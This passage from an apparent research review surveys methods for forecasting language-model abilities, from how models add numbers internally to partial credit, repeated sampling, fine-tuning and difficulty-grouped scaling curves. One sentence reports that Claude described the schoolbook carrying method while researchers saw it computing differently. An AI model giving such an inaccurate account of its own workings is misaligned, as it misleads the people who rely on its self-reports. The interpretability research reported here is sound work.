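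*Tokenization counts* (2024) measured how much the direction of digit grouping affects accuracy in addition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of one, two or three digits and normally group digits from the left. When the researchers added commas to force grouping from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same sums rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Without commas, the errors followed regular patterns, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were using a systematic method and that grouping from the left disrupted it.

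### What researchers find inside models

Scores can show that a method fails at some length, but researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to see what the method is. In the small transformer that Quirke and Barez trained, separate streams of calculation produced the separate digits of the answer. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the model combined three facts:

- the last digit of that column's total;
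- whether the next column to the right totals exactly 9, or 10 or more;
- whether the column after that produces a carry.

In effect, the model looked two columns ahead. It could add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one column, but was unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555, where it passes through two. An ordinary test would barely reveal the fault, because any two given columns both total 9 in only 1 in 100 random sums.

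Quirke and Barez saw the same pattern in models that they trained on 10- and 15-digit sums. This is the best support among these studies for the idea that one procedure can serve many lengths, since a longer sum has more middle digits. But they trained a separate model for each length, so the result doesn't show that a model that has learned short sums can do long ones. The method also differed for the first two and last two digits of the answer. The answer to a two-digit sum has at most three digits, so it has no middle digits, and a model taking a two-digit test might never use the part of the method that produces most of the digits in a long answer.

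Large language models seem to add in a messier way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even. Each raises the probability of answers that fit its pattern. For 226 − 68, many such weak signals together make 158 the most likely answer.

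About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy, which had been about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the pattern and by less on other sums.

This is evidence against a general procedure for short sums, but it isn't direct evidence of how the models handle five-digit ones. The researchers used only numbers and answers between 0 and 1,000, so that each fit in one token. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 would help little with a result near 60,000, so longer sums probably require something more. The researchers also warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

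They also found that in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published saved copies from throughout training, the heuristics built up gradually from early on and no other method replaced them. This is encouraging for forecasters because, if the same holds in other models, a rising score on short sums reflects steady growth in one mechanism, though it is still a mechanism for short sums.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed one sum, 36 + 59. It found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. The other used a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

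The stored fact is the part most likely to help with longer sums. The same internal feature was active when the model filled in a table of astronomical measurements and when it worked out the year of a journal citation, and every column of a long sum needs facts of this kind. The estimate is harder to extend. It has to fall within about five of the right answer to settle the tens digit, which allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 95 but less than 0.01% for a sum near 60,000. Estimating that precisely is close to working out the whole answer. A model that adds five-digit numbers must do something beyond these two paths, and the study doesn't cover what that is.

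Asking the model how it adds doesn't help. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw inside it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned separately how to do it.

*Addition in Four Movements* comes closer to comparing two lengths in one large model. The researcher trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, probes could read the carries in three-digit sums almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32. Another probe, trained on two-digit sums to identify only the form of the expression, such as whether both numbers were the same, also worked on four-digit sums. The model apparently recognises short and long sums in a similar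 way, but it may calculate them differently. The carry result shows only that the information is present, since a probe can read a fact that the model never uses.

### Training on short sums and testing on long ones

The most direct way to find out whether skill at short sums extends to long ones is to train a model only on sums up to a certain length and then test it on longer ones. Researchers call success on the longer sums length generalisation.

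In principle, short sums contain everything a model needs to add longer numbers. *ALTA* (2024) converted a hand-written addition program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The transformer answered every test sum correctly, at lengths from 1 to 50 digits. The paper also showed that a version containing only the rules needed for sums of up to three digits would work at any length. The transformer must run two more layers than the sum has digits, so it reuses its layers to handle longer sums.

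Trained transformers usually don't find such a solution by themselves. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) interprets their failures on longer sums as a sign that they learn shortcuts specific to the lengths in their training data.

*Position Coupling* (2024) shows how much the outcome depends on the model's design. A transformer needs labels marking each token's position in the text. Normally these labels number the tokens in order, so the units digits of two numbers get unrelated labels. The researchers instead gave digits with the same place value the same label, so the model could identify which digits belong in the same column. They counted a model as successful at a given length if the median exact-match score was above 95%.

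| Longest sums in training | Longest sums with a median score above 95% |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The researchers think the models trained on 40-digit sums could have handled even longer ones with a higher limit on the number of position labels. Models with simpler ways of marking position did not generalize well to longer sums. A forecaster who tested only the lengths used in training could easily miss this difference, because it appears on longer sums.

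The result doesn't hold for every kind of arithmetic. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) used labels based on the distance between tokens, and models trained on five-digit numbers could add 15-digit ones. The same change failed for multiplication. But when they added 10 to 50 long examples to the training data, models that had learned to multiply five-digit by three-digit numbers could multiply 35-digit by three-digit ones. A few examples of the target task can therefore change the target score greatly while having little effect on the proxy score.

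Researchers trained the models in these experiments specifically for arithmetic. General language models see sums of many lengths in their training text, mostly short ones, and nobody controls that mixture as carefully. The experiments show that a model that does well on short sums can either succeed or fail on long ones, but we can't use them to predict which a particular chatbot will do.

### Written steps and calculators

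A model that must answer immediately has to anticipate every carry, but if it can write out its working, it can start with the units. For 34,728 + 25,272, it can write that 8 + 2 is 10, put down 0, carry 1 and move to the tens. By the time it writes the final answer, all the carries are already in the text, so it doesn't need to look ahead. Researchers use the word elicitation for changes like this, which bring out more of what a model can do without making it larger.

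Written steps only partly solve the problem. *ALTA* notes that transformers still struggle with longer sums unless their training includes carefully constructed intermediate steps. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, says that earlier attempts to train models with written working had not produced a method that worked at every length. Still, the gain can be large in models trained to reason before answering. GPT-5, for example, scored more than 20 points higher with maximal reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

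A change in elicitation can break a link between two-digit and five-digit scores, even if the link was right for the conditions in which it was fitted. Suppose the largest GPT-3 had a calculator and used it correctly on 95% of five-digit sums. Its two-digit score was already perfect, but its five-digit score would be ten times higher. A link fitted to the earlier scores would be wrong by more than 85 points, although nobody had trained a larger model. In the comma experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even a change in punctuation moved scores by 14 to 22 points. A forecast for five-digit addition therefore has to specify whether the model may use a tool, how the numbers are formatted in the prompt, and whether the model may show its working.

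With a calculator, short sums might even become a better proxy for long ones, because the model no longer has to handle carries at either length. It still has to recognise that the question calls for addition, copy both numbers correctly and report the result. A five-digit sum then differs from a two-digit one mainly in having more digits to copy. The way numbers are split into tokens can still cause problems. *IGC* built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B and identified the grouping of several digits into one token as the main obstacle. Before the calculator could add, the system had to work out each digit's place value, which depends on the number's length when digits are grouped from the left.

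## Finer measurement of the hard task itself

Short sums can mislead a forecaster because a model may add long numbers in a different way. The forecaster can instead keep testing the long sums and look for progress too small to show in the usual score. A model that scores 0 out of 100 on five-digit sums might never get one right, or it might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. It might also get four of the five digits right every time and still score 0.

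Researchers have looked for this hidden progress by giving partial credit, by letting a model try the same question thousands of times, and by briefly training it on the target task. All three use the target task's own questions, so forecasters don't have to worry that an easier task tests the wrong skill. But each still needs a link between the faint signal it measures and the score being forecast.

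### Partial credit

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many sudden jumps to strict marking. They start from the independent-digit formula, with tokens in place of digits. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its exact-match accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is about *p*^*L*, but its expected number of wrong tokens is about *L* × (1 − *p*).

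They set *p*, the probability that each token is correct, to exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* and α are constants and α is negative, because loss falls as a power law as models grow. On a five-token answer, exact-match accuracy stays low and then climbs steeply, as in the formula for five-digit sums. But as *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 4 to 3, 2 and 1.

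To test this, they used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size.

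They also kept exact match and wrote more questions. A test of 100 questions can't measure a success rate between zero and 1%, so a weak model looks no better than one that can't add at all. With the larger tests, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks. This may be the more useful result for a forecaster, because it shows early progress on the same score that later jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked beyond arithmetic and found that at most five of 39 BIG-Bench metrics ever showed a possible jump. Exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top choice accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in an earlier hand-made list. That share is weaker evidence than it looks if those two metrics are also the most common ones. As a more direct test, the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks where performance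 had jumped. They used the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared gap between 1 and the probability a model gives to the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

The researchers could also create a jump deliberately by changing the measure. As small image networks grew, their error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply.

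### Would partial credit have given a forecast?

These results explain jumps that had already happened. To predict a jump, a forecaster would have had to choose the finer score in advance and then convert it into the ordinary one. Choosing the score is the easier step, because counting wrong digits is an obvious thing to try.

Converting a smooth score into an exact-match score is harder, because the same smooth score is compatible with very different exact-match scores. Suppose a model gets an average of one digit wrong per five-digit answer. Its exact-match score is 0% if every answer contains exactly one wrong digit, about 33% if mistakes are independent, and 80% if a fifth of the answers are wrong in every digit and the rest are perfect. Schaeffer and colleagues assume independence to connect the two scores, but they say the assumption is false and claim only that the resulting curves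 have the right general shape. The same assumption gave estimates of GPT-3's exact-match addition scores that were several times too high, which shows how inaccurate a forecast based on it can be.

Partial credit can also favor the worse of two answers. The correct answer to 34,728 + 25,272 is 60,000. A model whose only mistake is forgetting to carry from the units column writes 59,990, which has four wrong digits. An answer of 10,000 has only one wrong digit, so edit distance ranks it higher, even though it is off by 50,000 and 59,990 is off by 10.

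Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smoother score doesn't explain why exact match, the score evaluators care about, rises suddenly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports that MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, still show emergence when researchers score the log-probability of the right answer. Berti and colleagues likewise conclude that continuous scores smooth some jumps but not others. Wei and colleagues found that even a finer score that improves early may not show when the ordinary score will rise.

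Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They say that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that some published examples come from the choice of metric while others could be real.

Partial credit can replace a proxy task when an answer has separate parts, weak models already get some of them right, and the forecaster has evidence of how the partial score relates to full success. It doesn't help when the answer is a single word or a nearly correct result is worthless. For long practical tasks, someone must also break the task into steps, which is difficult, and decide which steps deserve credit.

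### Repeated sampling

Hu and colleagues keep the strict pass mark but make the test more sensitive. In their method, PassUntil, researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and check each attempt automatically. They stop after *r* correct answers, usually one or two, or at a cap such as 100,000 attempts. If the model needed *K* attempts, its estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*.

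Suppose a model's true pass rate is 1 in 10,000 on every question. With one attempt per question, it would score zero on a 100-question test 99% of the time. Even with 2,000 questions, as many as Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, it would score zero 82% of the time. Under PassUntil, the model would need 10,000 attempts on average to answer a question correctly, and the chance of reaching the cap without a correct answer is less than 1 in 20,000.

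A single question gives only a rough estimate. About one time in 20, the first success comes within some 500 attempts, which makes the pass rate look at least 20 times too high. Averaging *r*/*K* over many questions still gives too high a rate, because lucky early successes dominate the average. At this pass rate, the average would be about nine times too high with *r* = 1 and twice too high with *r* = 2. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), with *r* of at least 2, removes the bias.

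The next step is to fit a curve across model sizes. A model's chance of producing a whole answer is the product of its chances of producing each token. Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate as models grow, which gives:

pass rate = exp(−*c* × *N*^(−α))

Here *N* is again the number of parameters, and *c* and α are positive constants fitted to the task. Each time the model grows by a given factor, the negative logarithm of the pass rate shrinks by a constant factor. In an invented example, a model with 100 million parameters passes 1 time in 10,000 and a model with a billion passes 1 time in 100. The negative logarithm has halved, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in parameters.

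| Parameters | Negative log of pass rate | Pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1% | measured |
| 10 billion | 2.3 | 10% | forecast |
| 100 billion | 1.2 | 32% | forecast |

An ordinary test of 100 questions would probably have given this forecaster a zero and one or two right answers to work with.

Hu and colleagues tried the method on two series of models they trained, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The tasks were HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and two BIG-Bench tasks, naming films from emojis and working out dates.

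They made each forecast in two ways. The simpler way averaged the pass rates over all questions and fit one curve. The other fit a separate curve to each question, because a small model may have mastered the easy questions while still failing the hard ones. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, they forecast the model's loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relationship seen on easier questions.

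| Task and model series | Actual pass rate at 2.4 billion | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, mixed text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films from emojis, mixed text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best-known forecast, in the first row, was also the most accurate of the eight, differing from the actual pass rate by 0.05% of its value. The others missed by 2% to 21%, and on the emoji task the more elaborate method did worse than the simple one. These are still good forecasts, and the two BIG-Bench tasks test the method well, because an ordinary evaluation could easily have missed pass rates of 0.3%. But the forecasts extrapolated over only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because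 the researchers increased the training data in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much computation to train.

### Curves that accelerate

The formula didn't fit every task. Hu and colleagues also tested models on 20 questions from each of eight BIG-Bench tasks, in which a model must pick up deliberately unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of the tasks, pass rates improved faster and faster compared with the formula. On the other three, the smallest models didn't succeed once in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the shape of the curve.

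If a forecaster fits the standard formula to the early part of an accelerating curve, the forecast for larger models will be too low. For a dangerous ability, underestimating is worse than overestimating. The addition formula overestimated and predicted skills that GPT-3 didn't have.

Hu and colleagues prove that the acceleration can't come from tasks needing several steps in a row if each step follows their formula. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step holds the model back, so growth slows relative to the formula. The researchers suggest that a model contains more than one way of doing the task. A method that works poorly in small models but improves faster with size eventually takes over, and the curve bends upward. A formula with two such methods fitted the data better, but it has more adjustable constants, and they call their own check superficial. They fitted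 the results on these eight tasks afterwards and did not try to forecast them. If their explanation is right, a forecast based on a perfect fit to small models could still fail, because a method that barely contributes at small sizes may later determine the score.

PassUntil can replace a proxy task when a computer can check answers with little computation, blind guessing almost never works, and small models occasionally succeed. Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable because random guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. Lucky answers can occur in other tasks too, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, which a model might produce by accident.

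Other target tasks take too long to attempt thousands of times. Making 10,000 attempts at each of a hundred questions requires a million answers, which is practical when the answers are short. But if one attempt takes an AI system an hour, 10,000 attempts at a single task take more than a year of running time.

### Extra training on the target task

A model that never succeeds at a task from a prompt may succeed after fine-tuning, here a short period of extra training on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues found that performance still follows a flat-then-rising curve after fine-tuning, but the emergence point moves to weaker models, and more training examples move it further. They measure how the emergence point shifts as the number of examples shrinks, then extend that trend back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

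They measure a model's scale by its pretraining loss *L* and describe performance with a bent line:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and *A* is how steeply they rise afterwards. A model whose loss is above *E* scores *B*. They then let *E* depend on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

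The constants *k*, *a* and *C* come from fitting both equations to the scores of many fine-tuned models at once. To get the few-shot forecast, the researchers set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt.

In an invented case, models fine-tuned on 6,400 examples begin to improve at a loss of 2.15, those with 1,600 at 2.10, and those with 400 at 2.05. If *a* is 1, every fourfold cut in examples lowers the emergence point by 0.05, so three more cuts, to about six examples, give a forecast of 1.90. This forecast doesn't require a model that can already do the task from a prompt. But the measurements cover a 16-fold range of examples and the extrapolation covers another 64-fold, so a small error in the bend of the curve can change the forecast a lot. In the real experiments, too, the smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples.

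Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where they already knew the emergence point: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They used OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models with copies saved throughout training. They fitted the equations only to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, whose few-shot scores were at or close to guessing, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They measured loss in nats and counted a forecast as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point.

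All four forecasts succeeded. The researchers then tested how early the method would have worked by leaving out the latest copies of the small model, one after another, and repeating the forecast. The table gives the error in nats, with failures in bold.

| Latest copies left out | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | **0.985** | 0.026 |
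| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | **0.102** | **0.165** |
| 3 | **0.110** | **0.664** | **0.616** | **2.217** |
| 4 | 0.044 | **2.308** | **0.581** | **1.039** |

Snell and colleagues measure how far ahead they can forecast by dividing the compute used to train the first model that showed the ability by the compute used to train the most advanced model in the earliest successful fit. They could forecast across a 4.3-fold increase in compute on MMLU, 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on CoLA and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure counts a success that came after a narrow failure, and the researchers attribute that failure to noise. The CommonsenseQA figure depends on including every copy of the small model. Leaving one out changed the forecast from almost perfect to wrong by nearly one nat.

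The method's error bars did not account for that miss, as they put almost all the probability at least 0.85 nats from the true point. The error also depended on which training examples were randomly chosen. There were two random sets of examples at each size, and on CommonsenseQA, using one series of sets alone gave an error of 0.035, while using the other alone gave 1.557.

An error of 0.1 nats may also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16%. They forecast emergence at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest of these models, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A different method of estimating the uncertainty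 gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. They had no larger model trained on the same data, so the forecast remains untested.

Nobody yet knows why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. It may bring out a skill the model already has, or speed up the learning of a new one. Changing the model's parameters seems to matter, because varying the number of examples in the prompt hardly moved the point, while even a very restricted form of fine-tuning moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

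This method lets a forecaster do without a proxy task when every current model fails the hard one. It requires hundreds or thousands of solved examples, permission to fine-tune a series of models, and a target that needs only a few times more computation. It is less promising for tasks that combine many skills, such as long jobs for an AI agent, because narrow fine-tuning may not help much with them. Once an ability has appeared, forecasters can use ordinary extrapolation instead. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores, on abilities that were already improving, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation.

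### How often the curves hold

All of these forecasts assume that the pattern in small models continues in larger ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this holds for ordinary benchmark scores. They used results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes and tested them on 46 tasks. On 18 of those tasks (39%), the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of pretraining loss.

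The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed. Finer measurement could help with some of these tasks, since more questions reduce noise and repeated sampling might reveal early progress where scores look flat. However, many popular benchmarks are multiple-choice, so PassUntil can't be used on them. Finer measurement also can't fix a forecast when performance actually changes direction.

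Lourie and colleagues did not test the three methods, so the 39% is not a success rate for them. The figure also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another group that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other. The two groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second group's scores showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A curve that fits one laboratory's results may therefore not fit another's, and the lack of a trend may only mean that the models' losses were too similar.

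Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed the order.

Training small models poorly can also distort a curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining loss in models with as few as four million parameters. They found that small models were far more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a reliable curve. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. If the smallest models used in a forecast are badly tuned, they do worse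 than they should, which makes improvement with size look steeper than it is.

Even with good tuning, forecasts far beyond the measured model sizes can still be unreliable. The same researchers fitted several curves to separate samples of runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near those sizes but diverged widely at much larger ones, because each implied a different lowest achievable loss. These curves forecast loss, which is the most predictable quantity in the field. According to the 2026 paper, reliable curves for scores on particular tasks are still lacking.

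A forecaster can guard against some of this by holding back the largest available models and checking whether the smaller models' results predict theirs, as Hu et al. and Snell et al. did. This backtest works only if the available models show some sign of the target ability. When no model earns partial credit, passes even once in 100,000 attempts, or improves after fine-tuning, the target's own questions provide no basis for a forecast, and the forecaster has to use easier ones.

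## Easy and hard questions from the same benchmark

The target benchmark may already contain easier questions that can serve as a proxy. A benchmark such as MMLU mixes questions that small models can nearly answer with questions that no current model can answer, and its overall score averages the two. A forecaster can separate the two groups, track performance on each, and use the easy group as the proxy. Both groups have the same subject and answer format, so the proxy is less likely to test the wrong skill.

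Separating easy questions from hard ones also makes it possible to convert a fitted curve into a score more reliably. Forecasters who use repeated sampling often fit curves to the logarithm of the pass rate, but groups of questions with the same average logarithm can have very different scores. Two questions with pass rates of 100% and 1% have the same average logarithm as two questions with pass rates of 10% each, but the first pair's average score is 50.5% and the second pair's is 10%. This difference disappears when all the questions in a group are equally hard.

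### How to tell which questions are easy

Judging difficulty from the questions themselves works poorly. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried this on tasks from 17 benchmarks. Task length had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with difficulty, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Features based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, reached 0.19 when the predictor had seen similar tasks and 0.14 on a benchmark it had not seen.

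Researchers usually call a question easy if models tend to get it right. If the results used to sort questions include the model whose score the forecaster wants to predict, the easy and hard groups already reflect part of that score. Leaving that model out solves this problem, but luck can still distort the groups.

Suppose four models guess at random on 1,000 four-choice questions. On about 260 of them, two or more models will be right by chance. If a forecaster labels those questions easy and the rest hard, the four models average 55% on the easy questions and 14% on the hard ones. A fifth model that also guesses will score about 25% on both. Performance then seems to fall on easy questions and rise on hard ones, although all five models are guessing. The forecaster can avoid this by sorting the questions with one set of models and measuring the trends with another.

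### Two trends that cancel out

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty to explain why some scores stay flat and then climb. They tested 56 models on six tasks that show emergence, including MMLU and an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, using a continuous version of the Brier score. They ranked the questions using only models below the emergence point, so models above it had no influence on which questions counted as easy.

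As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. At first the two trends offset each other, which kept the overall score flat. The overall score began to climb when scores on easy questions started to improve again.

For example, half of the four-choice questions on a hypothetical test are easy and half are hard. Scores are the average probability each model assigns to the right answer.

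| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| C | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| D | 55% | 25% | 40% |

The overall score stays at chance for three models in a row, while scores on the easy and hard halves both change by as much as ten points. Someone tracking only the easy questions would see that score fall from B to C, just before the overall score jumped.

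On the hard questions, models A to C do worse than guessing. Wu and Lo attribute this to a distractor, an easier but misleading task inside the question. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the misleading one, which lowers their scores, and large models can do the real one. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, after learning how it turned out. A model that answers based only on whether the bettor won will be wrong whenever a good bet lost.

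One proposed explanation for the results on easy questions is double descent, a pattern seen in other neural networks. Performance improves with size, worsens around the point where a network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, including the mistakes, and then improves again. Double descent describes the curve better than it explains it, because large language models rarely fit their enormous training texts exactly.

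Sorting the questions into easy and hard groups might also produce part of the pattern. Models of similar size may share the same mistaken preferences. If medium-sized models make up much of the sample used for sorting, questions where they happen to favor the correct answer will end up in the easy group. Scores on the easy group would then peak at medium sizes and scores on the hard group would dip there, even without a distractor or double descent.

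### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the two trends into a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Rank the questions by the average score of models below the emergence point, and split them into an easy and a hard group.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, again using only models below the emergence point.
3. Extend both curves to larger models.
4. Combine the two forecasts into one for the whole test, which will lie between them.

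Because the fitted score is continuous, a forecaster who wants the percentage of right answers must also convert one into the other.

Wu and Lo compared their method with a single sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, fitted to all the questions together. When the overall score is flat, it provides little information for fitting a single curve, while the scores for the separate groups still change. Wu and Lo judge that their method does better, but they make the comparison through plots and description and give no error figures, so it is hard to say how much better it is or to compare it with methods whose errors are reported.

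The forecast is most fragile where scores on the easy questions stop falling and start rising again. According to Wu and Lo, this is also when the overall score starts rising sharply. Models below the emergence point therefore show the easy scores rising and then falling, but little or none of the second rise, which has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. In the invented example, extending straight lines from B to C gives 28% on the easy questions and 22% on the hard ones, so the forecast for the whole test is still 25%.

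A more flexible curve can turn upwards, but small errors in the scores may determine whether it does. A cubic is the simplest polynomial that can rise, fall and rise again. Suppose four models of evenly increasing scale score 30%, 40%, 38% and 34% on the easy questions. A cubic through those points forecasts a recovery to 38% for the next model. If the third score had been 39%, the cubic would forecast a further fall to 32%. Fitting the curve to many more models, as Wu and Lo did, reduces this sensitivity, but a curve that fits the existing scores well can still put the turn in the wrong place.

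Wu and Lo's choice of models also makes their check easier than a real forecast, because they knew each task's emergence point and could use the models right up to it. A forecaster working earlier would have fewer models and might not yet have seen the easy scores fall.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast scores by difficulty group before Wu and Lo did. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming problems before the model finished training, using only information available before training began. This makes the forecast stronger evidence than most backtests, because nobody could adjust the method after seeing the result.

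The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on each group by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. Their curve had the same form as the one Hu and colleagues later used in PassUntil, but it used training computation instead of parameter count.

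OpenAI published the plot for only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted even though small models had provided the most data on those problems. The report gives no reason for the shortfall.

The 15 missing problems matter more to someone trying to predict an emergent ability. Estimating a very low pass rate takes a huge number of attempts, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once. The forecast therefore covered a thousandfold increase in computation, but only for programming problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

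The report also names abilities that remained hard to predict. Its example comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. On one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted a low score with some confidence. OpenAI also noticed that performance on an individual HumanEval problem may occasionally get worse with scale, even when the average for a group of problems follows a smooth curve.

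### Later tests with many difficulty groups

The most detailed later test is *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), by Xu, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters and used the smaller eight to forecast the performance of the largest. They had each small model attempt every question 100 times and listed each question's pass rates in order of model size. They then grouped questions whose pass rates followed similar paths, so that questions in a group improved at about the same scale and didn't just share the same average pass rate.

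They fitted a separate curve to each group and kept only the groups whose accuracy rose with scale and looked likely to reach a reasonably high level. They used the forecast for those groups as a proxy for the whole benchmark. To convert between the two, they fitted a second curve relating existing models' scores on those groups to their scores on the whole benchmark, and forced it to pass through 0% and 100% at the ends.

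The table gives the errors for the 70-billion-parameter model across eight benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Forecasting method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss first, then the score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Several power laws joined together | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| One curve fitted to pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| One exponential curve fitted to accuracy | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| A curve for each difficulty group, with no groups dropped | 2.24 | 5.26 |
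| Full method | 1.55 | 2.68 |

Fitting each difficulty group separately made the forecasts more accurate, and dropping the badly behaved groups and converting the result to a forecast for the whole benchmark improved them further. However, the single exponential curve was more accurate than the full method on two of the eight benchmarks. On BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, the remaining groups contained only 53% of the questions, yet the forecast for the whole benchmark was off by less than half a point.

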